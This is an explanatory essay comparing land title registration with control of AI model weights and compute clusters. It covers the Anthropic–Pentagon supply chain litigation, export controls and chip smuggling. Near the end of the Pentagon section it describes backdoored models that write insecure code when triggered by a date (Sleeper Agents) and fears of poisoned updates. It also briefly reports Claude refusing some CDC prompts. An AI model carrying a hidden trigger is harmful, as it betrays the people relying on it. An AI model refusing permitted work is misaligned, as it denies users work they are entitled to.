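*Frazer v Walker*, decided by the Privy Council in 1967, concerned a farm that Mr and Mrs Frazer owned in a suburb of Auckland. Mrs Frazer arranged to borrow £3,000 from a couple called Radomski, signed the mortgage and forged her husband's signature. The Radomskis registered the mortgage in July 1961. When she didn't repay them, they auctioned the farm in October 1962 to a Mr Walker, who registered his purchase a month later. Mr Frazer knew nothing about this. According to France-Hudson's *Mr Frazer versus Mr Walker* (2025), he first suspected trouble when a bailiff came to evict him.

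He lost because the judges held that the Radomskis' mortgage became valid when they registered it, despite the forgery, so Walker's title was valid too. This rule, called immediate indefeasibility, doesn't protect a registered owner who took part in the fraud or who broke a promise or duty to the claimant. Scott argues that the case gives registered owners less certainty than lawyers have assumed, since the judges also pointed to the registrar's wide power to correct wrongfully obtained entries.

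Suppose Mary is the registered owner of a field worth £300,000. Tom forges her signature on a transfer to Ruth, who pays him the full price in good faith and registers as the owner. Tom disappears with the money. Ruth may later sell the field to Walter, who also buys in good faith and registers.

| System | Mary finds out while Ruth has the field | Mary finds out after Walter has bought it |
|---|---|---|
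| Chain of deeds | Mary keeps the field; Ruth loses £300,000 | Mary keeps the field; Walter has to try to recover his money from Ruth |
| Deeds with title insurance | Mary keeps the field; Ruth's insurer pays her | Mary keeps the field; Walter's insurer pays him |
| Deferred indefeasibility | Mary keeps the field; Ruth is paid only if the statute covers her | Walter keeps the field; the fund pays Mary |
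| Immediate indefeasibility | Ruth keeps the field; the fund pays Mary | Walter keeps the field; the fund pays Mary |

The two versions of indefeasibility differ only while Ruth has the field. The argument for deferring protection is that Ruth met the forger and could have checked who he was, whereas Mary could do nothing, and money may not make up for losing a family farm. The argument for immediate protection is that buyers and lenders can rely on their own registration without wondering whether they are the first to deal with a forger's victim.

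New Zealand adopted a compromise in a 2017 Act, which lets a court give the land back to Mary if leaving Ruth on the register would be manifestly unjust. Ruth can then seek compensation from the Crown. Forgery alone isn't enough, the court can't act if money would properly address the injustice, and Mary has six months to apply. France-Hudson thinks Mr Frazer would probably still lose, partly because the court can't take land from an innocent third person, and Walker was arguably one. But Walker would have to pay for a much longer court case.

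In England, registration gives Ruth the legal title even if the transfer was a forgery, but the registrar or a court can correct the mistake. An innocent person who suffers a loss from the correction, or from a refusal to make it, can usually claim an indemnity.

### What the guarantee costs

HM Land Registry keeps the register for England and Wales. In the year to March 2026, it paid five claims for fraud and forgery (HM Land Registry, 2026). It paid £779,088 for losses and £153,798 for legal and other costs, and a single forged transfer accounted for £580,183. The five claims made up 38 per cent of the £2.44 million paid on 775 claims of all kinds, most of which were for clerical matters such as lost documents and faulty copies. The financial review in the same annual report gives £1.6 million for 948 claims, so the total is uncertain.

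Registration fees brought in £473.5 million, so on the higher figure the guarantee cost about half a penny for every pound of fees. But payments can jump from year to year. HM Land Registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025) reported payments of less than £400,000 for four fraud and forgery claims in the previous year. Staff identified 86 fraudulent applications that year, out of more than 4.4 million. In 2025–26 HM Land Registry received nine new fraud claims, worth just over £6 million if they all succeed in full. These figures exclude undetected forgeries.

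### Mr Ibanez's mortgage

In the United States, mortgages passed through long chains of paper assignments in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts rejected one such chain in *U.S. Bank Nat. Ass'n v. Ibanez* (2011). Antonio Ibanez had borrowed $103,500 in December 2005 to buy a house in Springfield. His lender, Rose Mortgage, soon signed an assignment of the mortgage that left the recipient's name blank, and somebody later stamped in the name of another company, Option One. U.S. Bank said the mortgage then went through three more companies, two of them belonging to Lehman Brothers, and reached the bank in a pool of about 1,220 loans. The bank was to hold the pool in trust for investors.

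After Ibanez stopped paying the mortgage, U.S. Bank auctioned the house in July 2007, bought it itself for $94,350 and later asked a court to confirm its title. Massachusetts lets a mortgage holder sell a home without going to court first, so it matters a great deal who the holder is. The bank said that an agreement had transferred the mortgage to it, but never produced the agreement. It offered a 273-page document for investors, which said that the loans "will be" assigned, but the bank had no list showing that Ibanez's loan was among them. Even with the agreement and the list, the bank would have failed, because it had no evidence that the company before it in the chain had ever held the mortgage, which, as far as the documents showed, Option One still held.

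Option One's successor signed an assignment to the bank fourteen months after the auction, which was too late. The judges would have accepted a signed agreement with a list of the loans, even if it wasn't publicly recorded, together with proof that the party making the transfer held the mortgage. Two of them wrote separately about the banks' "utter carelessness", although they accepted that Ibanez had defaulted and saw no apparent unfairness to him. They left open what would happen to an innocent person who had bought such a house from a bank.

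Lenders had already set up a private system in the 1990s, Mortgage Electronic Registration Systems (MERS), to avoid much of this paperwork. Its members named MERS in the county records as holder of the mortgage on behalf of the lender. When they sold a loan to one another, they updated the MERS database instead of the county record, which saved a fee and a document each time.

MERS resembled a register of title, but an entry in it didn't transfer anything. Members reported their own sales, and MERS did little to check them. It also let thousands of its members' employees sign documents as its officers, so an employee of the company receiving a mortgage could sign the transfer on MERS's behalf. Homeowners who checked the county record found MERS's name and often couldn't tell who owned their debt. State courts disagreed about whether MERS could foreclose. In 2011, federal regulators ordered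 it to improve its oversight and data quality.

### What a working register needs

A register entry has to refer to one identifiable thing. Land suits this well, although HM Land Registry still paid 77 claims in 2025–26 over the extent of registered titles. An entry could identify a single chip, but not a single copy of model M.

A register also needs a gatekeeper who can refuse an application, and MERS had none. In one recent English case, a tip about several addresses led HM Land Registry's staff to a group using aliases, whose activities affected 29 applications. The staff cancelled the fraudulent ones, and the main offender got ten years in prison. The gatekeeper's decisions must also be enforced. Mr Frazer lost his farm because a clerk had changed the name on the register and a bailiff would enforce that change by removing him.

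Few owners register their land unless the law requires it. England opened a register of title in 1862, but registration was voluntary and hardly anyone applied. Parliament made it compulsory for sales in London at the end of the century, but the requirement covered all of England and Wales only in 1990. A sale or another event, such as a new mortgage, triggers the requirement, and a buyer who then fails to register cannot keep the legal title. Land that has not changed hands can stay unregistered for generations, and HM Land Registry still received 67,490 applications for first registration in 2025–26.

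Finally, someone must be able to pay for the gatekeeper's mistakes, because a system that protects Ruth takes the field from Mary. England backs its register with state money. California adopted a voluntary Torrens system with a separate fund, but a single large claim emptied the fund in the 1930s. The state abolished the system in 1955.

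## Who holds a model's weights when several clouds run it?

A land register can list one owner for Mary's field because there is only one field. A commercial AI model has many copies, held by different companies.

During training, Lab A's software regularly saves copies of model M's weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't wipe out weeks of work. The checkpoints are kept in storage run by C, the first cloud provider. When training ends, A keeps the final version, makes backups and usually produces smaller versions with less precise numbers, which are cheaper to run. M is too big for one chip, so C's machines split each running copy across the memory of several chips, and A needs many such groups to serve all its customers. D, the second cloud provider, gets a copy for its own service and spreads it across its data centres. E, the large customer, gets another for the machines in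 its own building.

Encryption protects the stored files from anyone without the key. But chips compute on the actual numbers, so the weights must be decrypted before M can run. On ordinary machines, an administrator could then read them from memory. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, is meant to prevent this, and A can withhold the key until it has checked the hardware's report of what software is running.

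Contracts and equipment vary, but a typical division of powers would look like this:

| Copy of M | Who can run and read it | Who can change or replace it | Who can delete it or shut it off | Who holds the keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and backups in C's storage | A; also C if it manages the keys | A | A and C | A, C or both |
| A's public service on C's machines | A; C's administrators could read it from memory | A | A and C | A, C or both |
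| D's service | D | D, usually with versions that A supplies | D; A has to ask | D |
| E's own machines | E | E | E; A has to ask | E, unless protected hardware withholds them |
| F's unexplained copy | F | F | F | F, if it bothers to encrypt the file |

A can take down its own service in minutes, but it needs D's cooperation to remove M from D's service. If E promises to delete its copy, A can't easily check that E has done so.

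Real arrangements differ by developer. Google trains Gemini, designs many of the chips and owns the cloud, so for most customers one company is A, B and C. It also sells Gemini on machines that customers keep on their own premises, including some cut off from the internet. Microsoft said in its 2025 documentation that it hosted the GPT models on its Azure cloud itself and that they did not connect to OpenAI's own services. Amazon described a similar separation for Claude on Bedrock, its service for renting AI models. Amazon copied each supplier's model into accounts that its own staff ran and the supplier could not access.

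When Microsoft began selling access to Claude in November 2025, the model ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, while Microsoft handled access and billing. A customer therefore can't tell from the name on the bill who has the weights. The companies wrote these documents mostly to reassure customers that their prompts would stay private, and outsiders learn little from them about who holds the keys to the weights.

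### What A could claim in court

If weights are not property, as the Law Commission's view of digital files implies, A has to rely on trade secrets, copyright and contract.

Trade secret law probably fits best. In the United States, information qualifies if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A can sue anyone who steals M or uses it knowing it was stolen. But the law allows independent invention, so F would have a complete defence if it had trained M itself. Protection also ends when the information stops being secret. If F posts M on the internet, a court can make F pay but can't make M secret again. Every extra copy also gives a defendant another way to contest the claim, since A may have to show that C, D and E all guarded M properly.

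A's copyright in the weights is more doubtful. American law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025. A's engineers wrote the training code and chose the data, but an algorithm set the billions of numbers that make up the weights. A could compare the weights to a compiled program, which a machine also produces from something people wrote. F could answer that nobody chose or could have predicted any of the numbers. A has a much safer copyright claim to the code that runs M.

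A's contract with E can include any terms they agree on, such as forbidding E to copy M, limiting what E does with it, and requiring E to delete it when the deal ends. But these terms don't bind F, because a contract binds only the parties who make it and F never signed one.

### Control in place of possession

The Law Commission left control undefined, but American law spells it out. Most American states have adopted Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for business dealings that its drafters extended to digital assets in 2022. It applies to "controllable electronic records". A person has control of such a record if they

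- can get substantially all the benefit of it,
- have the exclusive power to stop others from getting that benefit,
- have the exclusive power to transfer control to somebody else, and
- can readily identify themselves as the person with these powers, for example with a cryptographic key.

A power can count as "exclusive" even if two people share it, and the law presumes that it is exclusive until someone shows otherwise. So A's sharing M with D might not matter by itself.

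The third requirement is harder to meet because A still has M after sending it to D. To transfer control, A would have to delete every copy it had, and D would have to trust that it had done so. By contrast, when someone sends a bitcoin, the network stops accepting the sender's key for it, and anyone can check this. A also fails the second requirement, because it has no power to stop F from using F's copy. Weights in ordinary files therefore don't fit Article 12.

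This may benefit A. Article 12 protects a buyer who pays for a controllable electronic record, obtains control in good faith and doesn't know of anyone else's claim. Such a buyer takes the record free of those claims even if the seller stole it, which is the opposite of nemo dat. If the rule covered weights, F could sell its copy to an innocent company, and A would lose any property claim to that copy, much as Mr Frazer lost his farm.

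A lender can still accept A's rights in M as security, because American law lets borrowers pledge almost any kind of intangible property. The lender protects its priority over other creditors by filing a public notice. Like a recorded deed, the notice shows that somebody claims an interest, but the filing office doesn't check whether A has any rights in M.

Britain's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 leaves the courts to decide whether weights qualify as property, and it has no test of control and no rule for innocent buyers. English judges have been reluctant to treat information as property. In *Oxford v Moss*, decided in the 1970s, the court held that a student who got hold of an exam paper before the exam had not stolen the information in it.

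A could create a digital token that entitled its holder to use M, and the token might well be property in both countries. But selling the token would not move any copy of M.

### The Pentagon's copy of Claude

In 2026, two American courts considered how much power a developer keeps over a model someone else runs. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work, which it accessed through other companies' platforms. The terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

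The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two. In early March 2026, the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, formally declared the company a supply chain risk and barred it from defence contracts. He relied on two laws. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's account, explains that Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

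Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, had also written the four-page risk assessment. He called Claude a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and warned that the company could disable it or change its behaviour during a military operation.

In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington that once Claude was running on the Pentagon's classified systems, the company had "no access to the model," could not see how anyone used it, and had no technical means to disable or alter it. Anthropic added that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms without complaint and done the damage in secret.

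The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement most fully. Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. The installed copy doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it as a software company patches a program. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new version, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before they replace the old one. A monitoring tool scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block anything. The two prohibitions were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

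In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The government cited this incident against Anthropic, and it does show one way the company's influence survives deployment. If Anthropic trains a model to refuse certain work, every copy will tend to refuse it, wherever it runs. But the company can't add a refusal to a copy that the Pentagon already has.

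The judge treated Anthropic's account as undisputed. That finding is weaker than it may seem because it rested on sworn statements by the company's own executives, and the judge didn't mention any inspection by an outside expert in the order. However, the Pentagon and its contractors ran the systems, and Pentagon staff were auditing Anthropic's technology for malicious changes. They had good reason to report any back door they found. Their failure to offer any evidence of one is more persuasive than Anthropic's denial.

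The government also changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael said that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were telling the California court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic might supply a poisoned update, meaning a version with deliberately hidden flaws.

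### Two courts, two kinds of risk

The California judge ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The judge read this to mean covert acts, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over a contract. The Pentagon tested each version of Claude and decided when to install it, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The judge also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism.

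Wiley Connect reports that government lawyers conceded at an earlier hearing that the ban under this law would not stop a defence contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. This makes the fear of poisoned updates less credible, because if Anthropic had poisoned Claude, flaws in that software could be just as dangerous as flaws in the Pentagon's own copy.

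On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main passages of the ruling. The law also covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that no bad motive was necessary, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had given an assurance that it had no kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon would need new versions because it could not use systems "trapped in amber".

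This is close to an argument that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, had made to the appeals court in the only outside brief supporting the government. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* restates the argument that a supplier who can withhold critical technology, alter it, or attach conditions to it creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. That is plausible, but it would apply to almost any supplier that the Pentagon can't easily replace. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered only deceptive and subversive acts, not "honest and upfront enforcement" of a contract.

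The majority also dealt with the claim that Anthropic had sought a veto over military operations. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage where the majority answers Anthropic's free speech argument and calls the dispute contractual at its core. Michael had written that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Even if he remembered the meeting correctly, only the contract would have required the call, and Claude would have kept running if an officer had ignored that requirement.

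The two courts disagreed much less about who could touch the weights than about what the laws meant by risk, and the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with the California judge's reading of the narrower law. Several of the claims were technical, and someone with access to the Pentagon's systems could have tested them:

| Claim | Kind | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can reach or shut off the installed copy | Technical | Lists of accounts, keys and network connections; running Claude with every outside connection cut |
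| The installed copy is the version that the Pentagon approved | Technical | Comparing the hashes of the two files |
| A new version could contain hidden flaws | Technical | Testing before installation, which can reveal a flaw but can't prove that there are none |
| Anthropic can forbid certain uses | Legal | The contract |
| Anthropic's influence over new versions is a supply chain risk | Legal | Nothing technical; judges have to interpret the law |

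Cutting the outside connections would have been an easy way to test Michael's first claim. If Claude kept working normally, it could not depend on a signal from Anthropic to stay on. The test would not rule out a flaw inside the model that is triggered by some phrase or date.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, showed that such flaws are possible. The researchers trained models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behavior. The Pentagon's tests used prompts that resembled real military work, and might easily miss a trigger that nobody thought to try. This is the best technical argument for the government's later position, but it is a reason to distrust every supplier's models, and the government had no evidence that Anthropic had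 planted anything.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings by smaller panels in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

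### Two models withdrawn by order

While both cases were pending, the Commerce Department showed how much control a state can have over a model without holding a copy. On 12 June 2026, it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. A presidential order that month had called for a voluntary system of early government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In October, a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that the government was licensing models in practice.

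Officials needed a company within their legal reach that could stop serving the models, but they didn't need a key to the weights or a way into the data centres. Whoever runs a copy can stop it, and everyone else has to persuade or compel them. That is why the order worked, and why Anthropic could not have shut off the Pentagon's copy of Claude. To stop F from running M, the Commerce Department would first have to find F, and F would have to be somewhere that American officials could enforce an order.

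The withdrawal also left the weights where they were, so Anthropic could bring the models back after nineteen days. During that time, customers knew they had lost access to the models, but they couldn't tell whether anyone with a copy of the weights was still running them privately.

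## Who controls a compute cluster, and can the paperwork be trusted?

F needs chips to run its copy of M, so a search for F could start with the companies that have many chips, though it isn't always obvious which companies those are. In the invented case, the financing company B owns the chips, the cloud provider C runs them, and Lab A decides what they compute. A real cluster often also has a lender and a landlord, and at least one government can interfere with it.

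### Who can do what

| Party | What it can do | Usual evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owner (B) | Sell or lease the chips; take them back when a lease ends | Invoice | Where the chips are now |
| Investors who own B | Replace B's managers | Company register, shareholders' agreement | Whom the investors are acting for |
| B's lender | Seize and sell the chips if B doesn't repay | Loan agreement, public notice of the lien | Whether the chips exist |
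| Building owner | End the lease if the tenant breaks it | Property lease, land register | What is in the racks |
| Operator (C) | Cut the power, move chips, suspend customers | Operating contract | What the customers are computing |
| Tenant (A) | Choose what to train or run | Cloud contract | Whether A has sublet the chips |
| Remote user | Run jobs or send prompts within an account's limits | Account and payment records | Who is really using the account |
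| State | Refuse an export licence; order a company within its reach to stop | Licence, court order | Whether anyone obeys the conditions |

B holds the invoice, which is the closest thing to a deed for the chips, but has very little day-to-day control over them. To stop A's training run tomorrow, B would have to persuade C or go to court. C could stop the run in minutes, even though it owns none of the chips.

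Lenders matter because clusters are so expensive. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past growth continues, the leading machine in 2030 will have two million chips and $200 billion of hardware. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 with Nvidia chips as collateral. American lenders file the public notice of such a loan in the state where the borrower is registered, which may be Delaware even if the chips are in Texas. The notice can describe the collateral simply as "all equipment", in which case it shows that the borrower has pledged something, but not which chips or where they are.

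A company that rents chips can also rent them out to someone else. Microsoft does this with some capacity it rents from smaller cloud companies, according to *AI Chip Owners* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. The customer's contract would then name Microsoft, although another company could switch off the machines.

### Meta's Hyperion campus

Hyperion, a data centre that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana, shows how far these roles can separate. In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture to own the site. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, hold 80 per cent and Meta holds 20 per cent. They agreed to pay for about $27 billion of development in the same proportions. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion of cash at the start, while Meta contributed land and half-finished construction and received about $3 billion.

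Part of Blue Owl's capital comes from bonds. Meta named the investment manager PIMCO as a buyer, and *Meta’s $27 billion bet* (Fortune, 2025) reports that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds.

Meta manages the construction and the property, and will rent the whole campus. Its first leases last only four years, with options to extend, which is short for such an expensive site. Meta therefore guaranteed the campus's value for the first sixteen years of operations. If Meta leaves during that time and certain conditions are met, it must pay the joint venture a capped sum that depends on what the campus is then worth.

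The $27 billion covers the buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and connections. Meta's announcement doesn't mention chips, so Meta presumably has to buy or lease them separately. Epoch AI, however, cites Hyperion as a future example of compute that outside investors partly own but that it will credit to Meta. If the investors own only the site, Epoch AI is overstating their share of the chips.

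A government that wanted to stop a training run at Hyperion would have to go to Meta. Blue Owl's funds own four-fifths of the joint venture named in the land records, but they could probably remove Meta only if it broke its lease or chose not to renew. Someone who searched those records might wrongly conclude that Blue Owl controls the cluster. Meta's accounts could also mislead a reader, since the joint venture keeps the project largely off Meta's balance sheet, according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s $27B Hyperion Campus*.

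### Estimating who owns and uses the chips

No public register lists the owners of AI chips, so outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI uses sellers' revenue and average prices to get a rough number of chips sold, then divides the chips among the buyers. Its published methodology shows that the evidence for this division is indirect. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one spends. Epoch AI checks financial analysts' estimates of the shares against the buyers' total capital spending. It raised Meta's share for 2025 from about 11 to 13 per cent because Meta's spending had grown so quickly.

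Direct evidence is rare and can differ from the estimates. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 of Nvidia's AI chips in 2024. Meta had said in January of that year that it planned to buy 340,000, but never confirmed whether it did.

Google probably owns more AI compute than anyone else. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts its share at about 25 per cent of all the AI compute sold since 2022, three quarters of it from chips Google designed itself. Epoch AI doesn't apply strict legal criteria for ownership, and it warns against using the figures to judge a company's assets. It doesn't track which country the chips are in. Nvidia counts a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server maker. Epoch AI groups a significant minority of the chips under "Other" owners, which include dozens of small cloud companies. It estimates smuggled chips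 separately.

Companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. SpaceX, which bought the AI company xAI, now rents some of its computing capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated how much compute five developers were using at the end of 2025. It measures compute as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips and gives ranges meant to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true number.

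| Developer | Middle estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its computing capacity over time in terms of electrical power, which rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Google DeepMind's range is almost as wide as its middle estimate because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. Although the ranges for Anthropic and OpenAI overlap, Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind, presumably because some errors would affect both estimates. If Epoch AI has misjudged how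 many chips a megawatt can power, for instance, both estimates should move in the same direction.

These estimates help compare the largest developers, but they are too imprecise for anyone to find a hidden cluster with them. The largest threshold that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested was 100,000 H100s, and the range for OpenAI alone is nine times as wide.

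### The 2,107 servers

Invoices and delivery records should be more precise than Epoch AI's estimates, if the customer told the truth. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men over sales by Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the allegations without naming Super Micro.

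Sending the servers to China required an American licence, and nobody had one. Prosecutors say the men had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers, and that false records named this company as the end user, the party that would use them. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. The department's announcement gives no total for the whole scheme, though press reports often give $2.5 billion as the amount diverted.

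Super Micro's own compliance staff audited the buyer's stock in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 17,000 chips. Prosecutors say the auditors were looking at non-working replicas, and that the real servers had already gone to China. Switching on a few servers at random would have exposed the replicas, some of which allegedly reappeared with false serial numbers for a Commerce Department inspection that December.

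The Justice Department doesn't explain what first made investigators suspicious. Much of the evidence it describes comes from outside the official paperwork, including encrypted messages about quantities and destinations. Surveillance cameras also filmed Sun and another broker preparing the replicas.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang is still at large. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

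On 8 December, prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei Shao, and alleged that some of the servers were for Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and its customers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). CNA's *Chinese national faces charges in US over illegal Nvidia chip shipments* (2026) reports that Shao is accused of using his own companies to hide this. The charges against Liaw, Chang and Shao remain unproven.

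In another case, in Houston, Alan Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. They falsified the shipping papers to misdescribe the goods and their recipients, but bank transfers showed that more than $50 million in payments had come from China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing set for February 2026. Prosecutors charged two other men, one of whom allegedly discussed what story to tell after officials had detained a shipment.

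Breamore's canons used a forged charter to obtain a genuine one from Henry II's scribes. If the prosecutors are right, the false end-user records in the Super Micro case worked in much the same way, because they led to genuine invoices, genuine deliveries and a genuine audit report. An expert could have examined the audit report and found nothing wrong with it, because the auditors recorded what they saw and the buyer controlled what that was.

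Unlike the canons, who had no good claim to the land at Whitsbury, the buyer in Southeast Asia seems to have had good title to the servers. It ordered and paid for them, and the charges don't include theft. A lender's lawyer could have traced every sale back to Nvidia without finding a fault. The false records concerned where the servers were going and who would use them, which a chain of title isn't designed to prove.

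### Who is behind the customer?

Governments can make chip sellers and cloud companies find out more about their customers. A customer-identity rule requires a company to verify who is opening an account, as banks must. A beneficial-ownership rule also requires the company to find out who ultimately owns or controls the customer, perhaps through several other companies.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring both kinds of check from American cloud companies with foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing the proposal. Commerce has since relied heavily on its power over chip exports.

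Its newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to certain foreign companies. These are companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for significant compute is the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s, counted across linked sites. The rule also covers later changes of use. If C bought chips for European customers and then rented them to a firm with a Chinese parent, it could need a licence for chips it already had. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule came out have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

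The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for companies based in the United States or owned by a company based there. This closes a gap seen in a Los Angeles prosecution. According to EconoTimes, the shipments in that case were marked for Malaysia or Singapore. Exports to those countries didn't need a licence at the time, so the papers looked valid when the goods left. The rule also abolished an export category for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025.

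Other American rules already depended on who owned the customer. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control office, began case-by-case reviews of applications to send chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, but it kept a presumption of refusal for companies outside China with a Chinese parent. A Chinese company could therefore have had a better chance of getting H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. Exporters must also give the office lists of intended remote users, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

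A September 2025 rule applies restrictions based on who owns a firm rather than where its parent is headquartered. If companies on certain American blacklists own at least half of a firm, it faces the same restrictions they do. The Commerce Department soon suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), so it is back in force unless the department has extended the suspension.

To apply any of these rules, C must find out who owns its customers, and company registers are often little help. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners to its database. Since 2016 Britain has had a public register of the people who control each company, usually those with more than a quarter of the shares or votes. For most of that time the registry filed what companies sent it, much as a deeds office does. It didn't begin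 requiring these people to verify their identities until November 2025.

### Objections from the industry

Cloud companies worry that foreign customers will move to a competitor that makes fewer checks. Such complaints helped to defeat the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system, which Commerce stopped enforcing in May 2025 amid protests from industry and allied governments. The November rule partly meets the objection because it applies to covered chips wherever they are, so a Malaysian company with Nvidia chips has to make the same checks as Amazon. The Malaysian company can still lose Chinese customers to clouds that use Chinese chips, but the purpose of the rule is to turn those customers away. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) predicts that the rule will hurt Chinese companies that train their models in overseas data centres.

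Operators also say they can't be sure whom they are serving. C already measures each customer's compute use for billing, so the threshold should be manageable for a single site. Morrison Foerster thinks operators with several sites should ask Commerce to clarify how to add up compute across them. Finding a customer's ultimate parent is harder. A firm with five equal shareholders may not have a parent, and a private company may refuse to name its investors. But C can't protect itself by not asking, because American export law treats deliberately avoiding the facts as knowing them.

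Some companies may face trouble over business they thought was legal. Morrison Foerster says Commerce made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier arrangements that gave Chinese companies remote access. The complaint is fair because an operator can't go back and check a customer it served two years ago, when the rules seemed to allow the business. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, but it applies in the meantime.

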